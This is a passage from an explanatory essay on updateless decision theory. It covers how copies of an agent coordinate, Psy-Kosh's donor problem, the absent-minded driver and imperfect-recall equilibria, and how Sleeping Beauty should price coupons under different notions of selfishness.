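He then checked the cases for Dai's game and found that only two versions of M meet all three conditions. Both win, since one leads to A and B and the other to B and A. A builder could choose between them alphabetically.

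The conditions are less helpful in other games. They require each copy to predict the other's choice correctly and respond well to it, which amounts to requiring an equilibrium. In Dai's game, every equilibrium without randomizing is a good one. But suppose the players in the $100 and $200 game have numbers, so that M can treat them separately. An M that is certain the other player will press button 1 meets all three conditions, yet the players win $100 each when they could have won $200 each. McAllister was not optimistic that his approach would work in general.

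Nesov also objected that M is supposed to be a general algorithm that estimates probabilities from the world-program. The builder chooses the algorithm and must accept its answers. Nothing in Dai's game indicates whether copy 1 will take A, so a good algorithm should be uncertain, although a slight bias either way might be enough to coordinate the copies. When Nesov made a similar suggestion, Dai replied that he could find nothing in UDT1 that would produce such a bias.

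McAllister's example shows that UDT1 is compatible with winning, but it doesn't give an agent a way to win. UDT1.1 does, by putting the plans in a fixed order that both copies share.

### Copies that nothing tells apart

Choosing one policy for all instances can make them act differently only if their inputs differ. In Dai's game, UDT1.1 uses the numbers to assign the copies different choices. Without the numbers, every copy would have the same input, and the only two policies, "take A" and "take B", would both pay nothing.

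*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* turns this into an objection to the whole approach. It compares two games that an agent plays with an exact copy of itself. In the first, each player chooses heads or tails, and both get one unit of utility if their choices match. The agent knows that its copy will do whatever it does, so it picks heads for some trivial reason, such as alphabetical order, and wins. In the second, the players win only if their choices differ. The agent's best option is to choose at random, which wins half the time. If the copies' random number generators also produce identical results, it always loses.

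But these are the same game with the labels on one player's coin swapped. Classical game theory ignores the names of the options, so it analyzes both games the same way, but an agent that reasons about its copies can't ignore them. The post accepts the reasoning in both games and concludes that theories in the style of TDT will not produce a neat theory of games. According to the post, no future theory of rationality can fix this, because an agent can't win the second game against a perfect copy.

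One reply is that the players can break the symmetry if they see their own numbers, as in Dai's game. The objector answered that twins in a prisoner's dilemma who can see their numbers need not act alike either. This is true, and it matters for the argument that exact copies should cooperate, because numbered rooms make "cooperate in room 1, defect in room 2" a possible policy. With Hofstadter's payments, that policy produces $5 in total, against $6 for mutual cooperation, so copies that want the largest total still both cooperate. If the lone defector's payment rises to $7, the policy produces more than mutual cooperation, and the copies choose it instead.

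A shared signal can serve the same purpose as a number. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would prefer the other to swerve. A traffic light lets each driver go straight half the time while the other gives way. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium because each player's action depends on a signal correlated with the other player's signal.

Another commenter compared the two coin games to standard problems in distributed computing, where many processors run the same program. Getting processors to agree and getting them to differ are separate problems there, so different solutions are to be expected. If two processors can communicate and have independent sources of randomness, each can toss a coin *n* times and send the other its results as a number. The processor with the smaller number takes one role, and the processor with the larger number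 takes the other. This fails only if the numbers are equal, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, or less than one in a thousand for ten tosses. Perfect copies with identical randomness can't use this method, because each would receive the same number it sent.

### What a whole policy costs

Dai's game has four policies, but the number grows extremely quickly when an agent makes a series of observations. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) is an attempt to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power, and it begins with this problem.

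Suppose an agent acts at each of *n* steps, and let |*O*| be the number of possible observations at a step and |*A*| the number of possible actions. A policy specifies an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have made so far. There are roughly |*O*|ⁿ such sequences, so there are roughly |*A*| raised to the power |*O*|ⁿ policies. With two observations and two actions, a policy for three steps covers seven sequences, counting the empty one at the start, so the agent has 128 policies to compare. For five steps it has more than two billion, and for ten steps the number of policies has 308 digits.

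*UDT1.01* points out that for any policy, someone could devise an environment that rewards that policy and punishes every other. An agent that might be in any of these environments cannot, in general, use a clever search to avoid checking every policy. It would also need to know from the start how the environment responds to each one. That is an enormous amount of information for an agent that must choose before observing anything, and the usual descriptions of UDT simply include it in the agent's prior beliefs.

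Diffractor proposes ruling out most environments by assumption and then looking for something closer to UDT1. The algorithm improves its policy until it reaches a local optimum, where no small change makes it better, and does not coordinate actions across mutually exclusive situations. Diffractor hopes the result will usually be good enough in practice.

An agent that can change only one instance's action at a time might miss the best outcome in some of the games above. In Dai's game, it could start with both copies taking A, switch one to B, and reach the best outcome. But in the $100 and $200 game with numbered players, it could start with both pressing button 1 and get stuck there, because switching either player alone reduces the payment to nothing. Diffractor describes each instance as a player in one large game whose players all have the same utility function, and notes that even such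 a game can have equilibria worse than the best one.

The stag hunt is the traditional example. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. If each expects the other to hunt hare, both will hunt hare, although both would prefer the stag. Demski writes in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that UDT1.1 ensures an agent can "hunt stag with itself".

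He also describes a version called UDT2, which decides how long to think before it settles on a policy. This helps limit the computation required, but thinking longer is a kind of updating, which UDT is meant to avoid. An agent that thinks only briefly, however, may choose its policy based on very poor beliefs.

### Players who want different things

So far the instances have all wanted the same outcome, which makes the problem much easier. Slepnev's main argument in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* explains why. If all the players in a game have the same utility function, some joint plan gives them the highest expected utility they can get. No player can gain by departing from that plan, because any gain would raise the shared utility above its maximum. The plan is therefore an equilibrium, and the best one for every player.

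This argument doesn't require the players to be copies. Slepnev had said for years that UDT was useless in real life because an agent would have to prove detailed theorems about other people's minds. He then suggested a simpler rule for games where everyone has the same utility function. Each player should follow the simplest equilibrium that maximizes everyone's expected utility, and stick to it however their beliefs change during the game. The others only have to be fairly rational, since they have no incentive to cheat.

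Slepnev first claimed that a player could follow this rule without assuming anything about the others. A commenter objected that the plan may not be best if the other players are doing something else. In Dai's game, for example, copy 1 should not follow "A for 1, B for 2" if copy 2 will take A regardless. Slepnev agreed to the weaker claim that a player is "justified in assuming" that the others will follow the rule, and said he remained very unsure about the idea.

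Slepnev's argument fails for the prisoner's dilemma, because the players assign different utilities to the same outcome. Each player would most like to defect alone, so no outcome is best for both. Exact copies with the same input can still cooperate because their choices are linked, but the argument doesn't use that link.

Slepnev regarded the exclusion as a useful check on his argument, since players in a prisoner's dilemma do have a reason to cheat. He wanted to leave such games to a theory of bargaining, although it bothered him a little that his argument excluded even the perfectly symmetric version. He thought the argument could be extended slightly, so that any group of players who can together guarantee each member's highest possible payoff should do so, even if their utility functions differ. This extension covers the two stag hunters but not two prisoners.

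The same limit applies to the numbered rooms where a lone defector gets $7. If the copies care only about the total, "cooperate in room 1, defect in room 2" is an equilibrium and UDT1.1 selects it. If each copy wants the money for itself and the copies can't transfer money afterwards, the policy is no longer an equilibrium, because the copy in room 1 would do better by defecting.

It is hard to make sense of agents with separate origins even choosing a policy together. Demski compares UDT to moral theories in which people choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be. A single agent can coordinate its instances this way because they share the same prior beliefs. Two different agents may each choose behind a separate veil, using their own prior beliefs, and there is no reason to expect those beliefs to match.

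Dai drew a pessimistic conclusion from his own game. He had hoped that agents could reach a "good and fair" outcome for everyone by each pursuing their own preferences and taking account of the correlations between their choices. But if correlation can't always secure a good outcome for two copies with the same preferences, it seems even less likely to do so for agents with different ones. He said the problem "may be unsolvable", and suggested that it might be better to work from the top down, by specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences while working out how to get them to join the arrangement. His pessimism rests on one example, and McAllister's reply shows that the example depends partly on how M works. However, nobody in the exchange offered a method for agents with different preferences.

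Dai later posed a harder game. Two agents are identical except for their preferences, and they can't randomize. If they choose the same option, both get nothing. If they choose different options, one gets 5 and the other gets 4, depending on who chose which. Both agents want their choices to differ, but each prefers the outcome in which it gets 5. Dai could see no principled way to decide between these two outcomes. A fixed order of plans, which was harmless when the copies only needed to settle on one, would now determine who gets the larger share.

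## Does learning its own position mislead an instance?

An agent that follows UDT1.1 chooses its policy without using its input. Updateless theorists defend this apparent waste of information with problems in which information seems to do harm. In these problems, all the instances want the same thing and each draws the correct conclusion from what it sees, yet together they carry out a plan that each would have rejected beforehand.

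### Ten donors and a coin

A LessWrong contributor called Psy-Kosh devised one such problem, and Slepnev gives a simpler version in *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem*. Ten people who all want to help children in Africa go into separate rooms, and an organizer tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he picks one of them at random to be a "decider". If it lands tails, he picks nine. He tells each person whether she is a decider but nothing about the others. Each decider says "yea" or "nay", and he then makes a donation:

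| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| The deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten agree beforehand that deciders will say "yea", the average donation is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000, or $550. "Nay" guarantees $700, so they should agree on "nay".

Now one of them learns that she is a decider. She had a 10% chance of this on heads and a 90% chance on tails, so she should be 90% sure that the coin landed tails. If the other deciders reason as she does, "yea" is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100, or $910, which is more than $700. Every decider makes the same calculation, so they all say "yea" and the charity loses $150 on average.

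Slepnev did not consider it sufficient to reply that UDT requires "nay". Respondents also had to find the error in the calculation that leads to $910.

The error is hard to find in the update itself. A person who learns that she is not a decider should be 90% sure of heads, so to her "yea" is worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100, or $190. Each person is equally likely to be a decider or not, and the average of $910 and $190 is $550, the value of "yea" beforehand. The two updates are therefore consistent, but only the deciders, to whom "yea" looks good, get to speak.

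One commenter described a version in which acting on the same 90% leads to a good decision. The deciders get rocks, and an outsider opens one door at random and decides for everyone. He should say "yea" if he finds a rock, which is worth $910 on average, and "nay" otherwise, which is worth $700. He finds a rock half the time, so this plan is worth $805 on average. It works because he is more likely to find a rock, and so to say "yea", when the coin has landed tails. In the original problem there is always at least one decider, so if deciders plan to say "yea", they will say it on heads too.

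### A transfer from red rooms to green rooms

Psy-Kosh reworked a thought experiment by Yudkowsky about copies of an agent. In Yudkowsky's version, an experimenter uses a binary digit of pi that the agent doesn't know as a coin. On heads, she makes 18 copies of the agent in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, she makes 2 in green rooms and 18 in red rooms. She asks every copy in a green room whether she should give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room, and she does so only if they all say yes. The copies care about one another, and each dollar matters equally to whoever has it.

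On heads, the green rooms gain $18 and the red rooms lose $6, a net gain of $12. On tails, the green rooms gain $2 and the red rooms lose $54, a net loss of $52. Before the experiment, saying yes is therefore worth 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 52, or −$20. A copy that wakes in a green room and updates should be 90% sure of heads, so it values saying yes at 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52, or +$5.60.

This is already a decision about how to divide money among instances. The copies in green rooms approve a payment to themselves, while the copies in red rooms bear the cost and have no say. Each copy is equally likely to wake in either colour, so beforehand it expects to lose a dollar from the arrangement (half of $1 minus half of $3). Selfishness doesn't explain why the green-room copies agree, since they give the losses in the red rooms full weight. (A copy with indexical preferences would want its dollar whatever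 it believed about the coin.)

Yudkowsky also removed the transfer, to check whether the copies' concern for one another was responsible. In this version the agent wants more paperclips to exist, and a yes from the green rooms creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The expected value of saying yes is −1 paperclip before the agent learns its room's color and +0.6 once a copy learns it is in a green room.

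He took this to show that an agent would not want its future versions to update on which room they woke in. But he disliked the argument's implications. An agent that never updates on its own situation seems to have no evidence that it isn't a Boltzmann brain, a mind formed briefly by random fluctuations. Psy-Kosh's version also made the argument harder to limit to strange cases, because it uses ordinary people and an ordinary observation.

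### Counting the other instances twice

Another commenter on Slepnev's post accepted the 90% but objected that calculating $910 gives the decider full credit for the donation, although on tails eight other people help to determine it. Suppose she takes credit for a ninth of the donation on tails and all of it on heads. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100, or $110, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700, or $140. These are a fifth of the original $550 and $700, so the decider says "nay".

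The choice of beliefs and the choice of how to assign credit give four possible calculations:

| | Credit for the whole donation | Credit for an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sure of tails | "yea" $910, "nay" $700 | "yea" $110, "nay" $140 |
| 50% sure of tails | "yea" $550, "nay" $700 | "yea" $106, "nay" $389 |

The calculation that favors "yea" counts the nine deciders twice. It raises the probability of tails because more people are deciders on tails, and then it also assigns the influence of all nine to a single decider. The calculation in the bottom right corner doesn't count them at all. It favors "nay" here, but it would still favor "nay" if the prize for "yea" on tails were $1,500, even though the ten would then do better with "yea".

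Philosophers know both errors from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier waking. "Thirders" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because over many experiments a third of her wakings follow heads. "Halvers" think she should stay at 1/2.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) describes a choice that a thirder who follows EDT gets wrong. Left pays 5 on heads, and Right pays 2 at each waking on tails. Beforehand, Left is worth 2.5 and Right 2. This thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5, or 5/3. She values Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2, or 8/3, because she expects to make the same choice at both wakings. She counts the number of wakings twice, so she picks Right. A thirder who follows CDT counts only the present waking, values Right at 4/3, and correctly picks Left.

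A halver who follows CDT makes the opposite mistake. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) contains an example equivalent to offering Beauty a bet at every waking that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. She accepts because each bet looks slightly favourable. On tails she accepts twice and loses $2, so she loses 45 cents per experiment on average.

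None of this proves that thirders have the wrong beliefs. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that the usual updates have their own epistemic support, and that a belief isn't faulty just because it works badly with one theory of choice. A UDT agent avoids the dispute by never forming the belief. As *Another attempt to explain UDT* explains, it gives each possible world a fixed weight and adds up the weighted results of its answer across every world where an instance faces the same decision. The heads and tails worlds each contain at least one decider and keep a weight of one half, so the agent compares $550 with $700.

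### The absent-minded driver

The same conflict can arise for one person with a poor memory. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a driver in a bar, planning his trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. The second leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, for a payoff of 1. The two intersections look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. His decisions at the two intersections are like those of two copies that receive the same input.

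If the driver can't randomize, he can't get home, and his best plan is to continue at both intersections, for a payoff of 1. But once he reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be either one, so exiting seems to be worth (0 + 4)/2, or 2. He now prefers to exit, even though he always knew he would reach an intersection and his goals haven't changed since he was in the bar.

Randomizing helps him without removing the conflict. If he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, his average payoff is

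4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, which gives him 4/3. Under this plan he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so when he arrives at one, he should assign a probability of 3/5 to its being the first. If he now reconsiders *p* for the rest of the trip, a new *p* is worth 4*p* − 3*p*² from the first intersection and 4 − 3*p* from the second. The weighted average is highest when *p* is 1/3, so he wants to exit twice as often as he planned. The only plan he would not want to revise this way is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19 when he evaluates it in the bar.

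Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that the trouble may come from applying expected utility here at all. In Leonard Savage's account of rational choice, the state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent does, but whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what he did at the first. When he reconsiders *p*, he accounts for its effect on the rest of the drive but treats his chance of already having passed the first exit as fixed.

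The conflict disappears if he assumes that he controls only the current intersection and will continue with probability 2/3 at the other. Exiting is then worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4, or 8/5. If he continues from the first intersection, he gets 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, an average of 2. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

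Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry defended this as the only correct analysis. They argued that a driver at one intersection can't determine what happens at another, and called the contrary belief a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that it is no less mysterious for the driver to assume a change of mind will happen only once when identical circumstances will arise again. A defender of TDT could give the same reply. Itzhak Gilboa treated the driver as two independent agents, but that allows a plan worth 2 in which one agent exits and the other continues. A driver who can't tell the intersections apart can't carry out that plan.

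Piccione and Rubinstein did not think any one of these analyses resolved the paradox, but they regarded committing to the best initial plan as "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

### When the best policy is stable for each instance

The driver's indifference at 8/5 follows from a general theorem that Piccione and Rubinstein prove. If a policy is the best beforehand, no instance can gain by changing its own action, provided it takes the other instances' behaviour as given and weights its possible positions by how often the policy leads to them. On AI alignment forums, a version of this result is known as "UDT = CDT+SIA". SIA, the self-indication assumption, is the thirder's rule of weighting a possible world by the number of instances in it that could be oneself.

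The proof considers a policy change in which the agent, on some observation, moves a tiny amount of probability from one action to another. The chance that this alters two decisions in the same run is negligible, so the change in expected utility is the sum, over all decisions, of how often each arises multiplied by what the switch gains there. The thirder's beliefs are proportional to these frequencies. If an instance with those beliefs sees a better action, shifting a little probability to it improves the policy, so the original policy was not the best.

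The driver always reaches the first intersection, where continuing gains 4 − 3*p*. The driver reaches the second with probability *p*, and continuing there loses 3. Weighted by these probabilities, the sum is (4 − 3*p*) − 3*p* = 4 − 6*p*, which is zero when *p* is 2/3.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023), which builds on earlier work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, studies two combinations of beliefs and decision theory that have this property. A causal thirder includes the other instances in its beliefs but assumes it influences only its own action. An evidential halver leaves them out of its beliefs but assumes that every instance with the same observation will act as it does. Both count the other instances once. As an evidential halver, the driver learns nothing about his route by arriving at an intersection,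 because every possible route includes one. He values each *p* at 4*p* − 3*p*², as he did in the bar, and chooses 2/3.

These results assume that the instances have the same utility function and know both the environment and the policy they are following. They must also respond only to their present observation and, if they randomize, do so independently. A predictor fits the framework if it works by running a copy of the agent, but it is unclear how to include one that reasons about the agent's program in some other way.

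The evidential combination also requires that instances with other observations keep to the existing policy. This condition can fail for Psy-Kosh's donors. If Alice and Bob are two of the ten, "Alice is a decider" and "Bob is a decider" are different observations. Alice has ordinary evidence that the coin landed tails, and even a halver would update on it to 90%. If she also believes that Bob will answer as she does, she again values "yea" at $910.

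### Stable policies that are not the best

The converse of the theorem is false. *CDT EDT UDT* changes the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, so he should always continue. But if his policy is always to exit, any intersection he reaches must be the first. If he continues just this once, he expects to exit at the second and get 0 instead of 1, so a causal thirder keeps exiting. The post gives this as a reason to find the causal combination implausible, and says UDT policies are only a subset of the policies that combination allows.

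The evidential halver avoids this trap because his choice covers both intersections. He can still get stuck on a worse policy when it covers more than one observation, since he reconsiders his response to each observation separately. For example, two numbered players are stuck if each presses button 1 for $100 when both could have pressed button 2 for $200.

In the donation problem, both plans are stable for a decider who assumes her choice doesn't influence anyone else's. If the others say "yea", saying "yea" is worth $910 on average. Saying "nay" alone would cause a disagreement on tails and produce $700 only on heads, for an average of $70. If the others say "nay", joining them is worth $700 and saying "yea" alone is worth $10. "Nay" looks like a mistake if she counts the other deciders twice, and counting them once makes it stable again without ruling out "yea".

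The green-room copies have the same problem. If all of them will say yes, each believes that refusing would block a transfer worth $5.60, so none refuses, even though the policy costs $20 on average. Correct beliefs and a modest view of one's own influence are therefore not enough to prevent the bad transfer. The copies also have to settle on the better of two stable policies, which they can do by comparing whole policies from the position they were all in beforehand.

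Tewolde and colleagues explain the gap by treating a policy's expected utility as a polynomial in the probabilities it assigns to actions. The best policy maximizes this polynomial. An evidential halver stops at any point where changing the response to one observation can't raise expected utility. A causal thirder stops at a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, where no small change to the policy gives a first-order improvement. Such a point can be a local maximum far below the global one.

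Finding a stable policy can be easier than finding the best one. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, even in games with a single kind of observation and at most three moves, so no efficient general method exists unless many famously difficult problems also have one. Finding a policy that is stable for an evidential halver is NP-hard too. But finding one that is stable for a causal thirder belongs to a class of problems that suits local search, so an agent can look for such a policy by repeatedly making small improvements, as in Diffractor's *UDT1.01*.

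In games with several players, a stable outcome can't be assumed to exist. Piccione and Rubinstein noted that some games would have none if forgetful players could revise their whole plans during play. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended the causal approach to such games and showed that an equilibrium always exists if each self controls only its present action. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) also finds that every such game has a causal equilibrium.

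## What does a policy chosen in advance say about shares?

Psy-Kosh's donors all had the same goal, and the driver had the same goal at both intersections, so nobody had to ask who would benefit from the best policy. Suppose instead that two exact copies of an agent sit in separate rooms, and each wants money only for itself. A fair coin flip decides which one gets $100. The winner may send any part of the money to the other room. Should it send anything?

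### Two copies and a coin

The link between the copies doesn't give the winner a reason to share. In the prisoner's dilemma, a copy that cooperates can expect its duplicate to cooperate too, and gains from that. Here the copy without the money has no choice to make. Sending $50 is good evidence that the other copy would have done the same if the coin had landed the other way. But it didn't, so the winner only ends up $50 poorer. An agent that has updated on winning will keep the money, whether it follows CDT or EDT.

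A policy chosen before the toss gives a different answer. Suppose the copies have no other money, and the value of money to each of them is the square root of the amount, so that every extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. If the winner keeps everything, each copy has an even chance of $100 or nothing, which is worth ½√100 + ½√0, or 5. If the winner sends half, each copy is sure of $50, which is worth √50, or about 7.07. In general, a policy of sending *t* dollars is worth

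½√(100 − *t*) + ½√*t*

| Amount the winner sends | Value to each copy before the toss |
|---|---|
| $0 | 5.00 |
| $1 | 5.47 |
| $10 | 6.32 |
| $25 | 6.83 |
| $50 | 7.07 |
| $100 | 5.00 |

Even sending a single dollar helps, because a copy with nothing gains one unit of value from it, while the winner loses only about 0.05. The arrangement works like insurance, in that each copy gives up part of a possible win in return for a payment if it loses.

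Sharing is still worthwhile if it wastes some of the money. If splitting the $100 costs $10 in fees, each copy gets $45, which is worth 6.71. Keeping would be the better policy only if the fees exceeded $50.

This argument doesn't require either copy to care about the other. Before the toss they have the same prospects, so they rank these policies in the same order. Armstrong argues more generally that identical agents who follow identical strategies can't gain at each other's expense, at least on average.

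The copies must follow identical strategies, though. If they are numbered, copy 1 would do better under the policy "copy 1 keeps a win and copy 2 hands it over", which guarantees it $100, worth 10. Copy 2 would prefer the reverse. A program that both copies run can't favour each of them over the other, and if it makes each copy favour itself, the winner keeps the money and the policy is worth 5 again. The argument for an even split therefore assumes that the copies either choose before they know their numbers or consider only policies that ignore the numbers.

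The same calculation suggests an even split for the numbered rooms, where the copy in room 2 collects $7 and the copy in room 1 collects nothing. If both value money by its square root and neither knows its room yet, sending $3.50 to room 1 gives each an expected utility of 1.87, compared with 1.32 if room 2 keeps everything.

### Efficient shares and equal shares

The even split depends on the square-root utility. If every dollar is worth the same to a copy, a policy of sending *t* dollars is worth ½(100 − *t*) + ½*t*, which is 50 whatever *t* is. Keeping and splitting are then tied, so any fee for splitting makes keeping better. With a $10 fee, splitting is worth 45 and keeping is still worth 50.

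Square-root utility gives almost the same result if the copies are already well off. Suppose each has $10,000 before the toss. An even chance of another $100 is then worth about as much to a copy as a certain $49.94, so sharing benefits each copy by only about six cents. A total fee of more than 13 cents would make sharing a bad policy. The case for sharing is therefore strong only when the prize is large compared with what the copies already have.

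Splitting can be worse even without a fee. If each copy needs $80 for a ticket home and has no other use for money, giving one copy the whole prize gets that copy home, while dividing it equally gets neither there.

The best policy can also give everything to one copy regardless of who wins the toss. Suppose value is again proportional to money, but one copy will get three times as much value from each dollar as the other, and they don't yet know which. A policy of always giving that copy the $100 is worth ½ × 300 + ½ × 0, or 150, to each of them beforehand. An even split is worth ½ × 150 + ½ × 50, or 100, and letting the winner keep the money is also worth 100. With diminishing returns, the best division is less extreme but still unequal. If one copy's utility is three times the square root of its money and the other's is the square root of its money, the best division gives them $90 and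 $10 respectively, which is worth 15.8 to each beforehand, compared with 14.1 for an even split.

This example assumes that the copies don't know which of them gets more from a dollar. If they do know, the copy that gets less from a dollar expects 50 if the winner keeps the money and nothing if the other copy always gets it. It has no reason to agree to the second policy, so the copies need some rule for bargaining.

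A small cost on each dollar sent also makes the best policy unequal. If ten cents of every dollar sent are lost, and the copies have the same square-root utility, the winner should send about $47. It keeps $53 and the other copy receives $43. An equal split would leave each with about $47, but this is worth slightly less to both of them before the toss.

Transfers can create value as well as destroy it. Comments on *Where do selfish values come from?*, a 2011 post by Dai, describe an egoist who is about to go through a copying machine. One copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. If the egoist thinks it is equally likely to become either copy, it expects half a unit from the selfish choice and a whole unit from the generous one. It therefore wants the chooser to be generous, even though the chooser then gets nothing. This argument for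 giving doesn't depend on diminishing returns, and it doesn't lead to equal shares.

A commenter on an earlier post by Dai, *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), applies similar reasoning to two agents, only one of which will ever exist, with equal probability. Whichever exists can produce an amount *U*₁ of what it values or a larger amount *U*₂ of what the other would have valued. The expected amount of each kind of value is *U*₁/2 if each agent would serve itself and *U*₂/2, which is larger, if each would serve the other. The commenter recommends that each serve the other, as a kind of trade, although this leaves the agent that exists with nothing it wants.

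In all these examples, the favoured policy is the one with the highest expected value beforehand, which economists call ex ante efficient. That policy divides the money equally only if the copies get the same diminishing value from money and sending it costs nothing. Someone who thinks the copies should share equally in other conditions needs the further premise that unequal outcomes are themselves bad or unfair. A premise that the copies should have equal chances isn't enough, since a fair coin already gives them equal chances when the winner keeps everything.

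### What Sleeping Beauty should pay for a coupon

So far each copy has valued only its own money. The best policy may change if the copies also value one another's money. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory shows this with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails.

At every waking, Armstrong offers Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she has to decide the highest price *x* she would pay for it. Every pound is worth the same to her. Armstrong works out *x* using only the coin's original odds, the fact that she will answer the same way at each waking, and what she cares about, without asking what probability she should give to tails when she wakes.

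Suppose she wants the total welfare of her waking selves to be as high as possible. On heads, she buys one coupon and loses *x*. On tails, she buys two, each of which earns 1 − *x*. Buying is therefore worth

½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

and she should buy at any price below two-thirds of a pound. The price is the same if she wants the money for some cause outside herself, since both of her selves would pay their winnings into it.

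If she cares instead about the average welfare of her waking selves, the second coupon on tails doesn't count as an extra gain. Two selves who each earn 1 − *x* have an average of 1 − *x*. Buying is then worth

½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*

so she should pay no more than half a pound. These are the prices one would expect from a thirder and a halver, but both calculations give tails a probability of one half.

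On Sunday, before the experiment, Beauty can work out which price she wants her later selves to pay. Armstrong assumes that she can commit them to it, unless they will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences. The assumption therefore doesn't cover selfish copies, since each wants the money for itself. If an agent chooses to split the $100 evenly and a machine then turns the agent into two selfish copies, the assumption doesn't bind the winner to the original's choice.

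To find a price for selfish copies, Armstrong uses another principle. If two problems have the same setup, the same possible combinations of linked decisions, and the same utility for each agent under each combination, the agents should decide the same way in both. He acknowledges that a causal theorist could object that this assumes EDT's reasoning. He suggests defending the principle as a deal that all selfish agents would want everyone to follow.

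Applying it requires a definition of selfishness, and Armstrong finds two. He calls the possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads only one of them exists, and on tails both do. The utilities below are Sleeping Beauty's if every copy buys at price *x*:

| | Chance | Total welfare | Average welfare | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | ¼ | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
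| Heads, only Snow White exists | ¼ | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | ½ | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Highest price worth paying | | ⅔ | ½ | ⅔ | ½ |

A physically selfish Beauty cares only about the copy that is physically her, so nothing matters to her in a world where only Snow White exists. Her average is ½ − ¾*x*, half of what it would be if she cared about total welfare, so the most she should pay is the same as in that case. A psychologically selfish Beauty regards whichever copy exists on heads as herself, since that copy has the same mind. Her utilities match those of a Beauty who cares about average welfare, so she should pay at most half a pound.

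Armstrong had earlier argued only for the price of one half. A LessWrong contributor, Beluga, disputed this in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014), using a machine that creates one person if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Nobody exists before the coin toss, so nobody can make a commitment. If the people all have the same goal, we can imagine a benevolent creator who shares it and designs them to use the best price. But a creator can't share all the goals of selfish people, because those goals conflict.

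Beluga therefore imagines a gnome waiting in each of two cells. If a person appears in its cell, the gnome adopts that person's goal. Before the toss, each gnome has a one-quarter chance of an empty cell, a one-quarter chance of a person after heads, and a one-half chance of a person after tails. Buying at price *x* is therefore worth ½ − ¾*x* to the gnome, so it recommends buying at any price below two-thirds.

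The gnomes can also give bad advice. If the people care about total welfare, a gnome who sees one of them and reasons in this way recommends paying up to 4/5, though the best policy is to pay only up to 2/3. Beluga compares this to the mistake that leads Psy-Kosh's donors to say "yea". A commenter explained the discrepancy by pointing out that the gnome in an empty cell doesn't care about anybody, while a person who cares about total welfare would want to avoid the loss in the other cell. The gnomes give selfish people a price of 2/3 because Beluga's selfish people, like the gnomes, are indifferent to worlds in which they don't exist. A psychologically selfish person would reject that assumption.

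Armstrong concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept, and that agents able to change their definition of it will have a motive to do so. The definition can also affect how the $100 is divided. Suppose the agent chooses a policy before the machine copies it. If it regards only the copy in its original body as itself, it most prefers the policy that gives that copy everything, which is worth 10 on the square-root scale. If it thinks it is equally likely to become either copy, it prefers the even split. Ordinary self-interest doesn't settle which view the agent should take, because ordinarily it has only one future self.

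In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai asks whether halvers and thirders really disagree about preferences and, if so, where those preferences come from. Armstrong's table shows which price goes with each set of preferences, but a person who doesn't know whether she cares about total or average welfare can't use it to choose a price.

The question of shares doesn't arise in the coupon problem either, because each copy buys its own coupon and can't pass money to another. Armstrong's full theory lets agents cooperate even if they aren't identical. He defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach, and calls it self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. In a prisoner's dilemma, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming because players who believe it both cooperate. "We will choose differently" isn't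 self-confirming, because players who believe it expect $5 from defecting and nothing from cooperating, so both defect and therefore choose alike. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent willing to do the same, then maximizes expected utility given that linking and the original probabilities.

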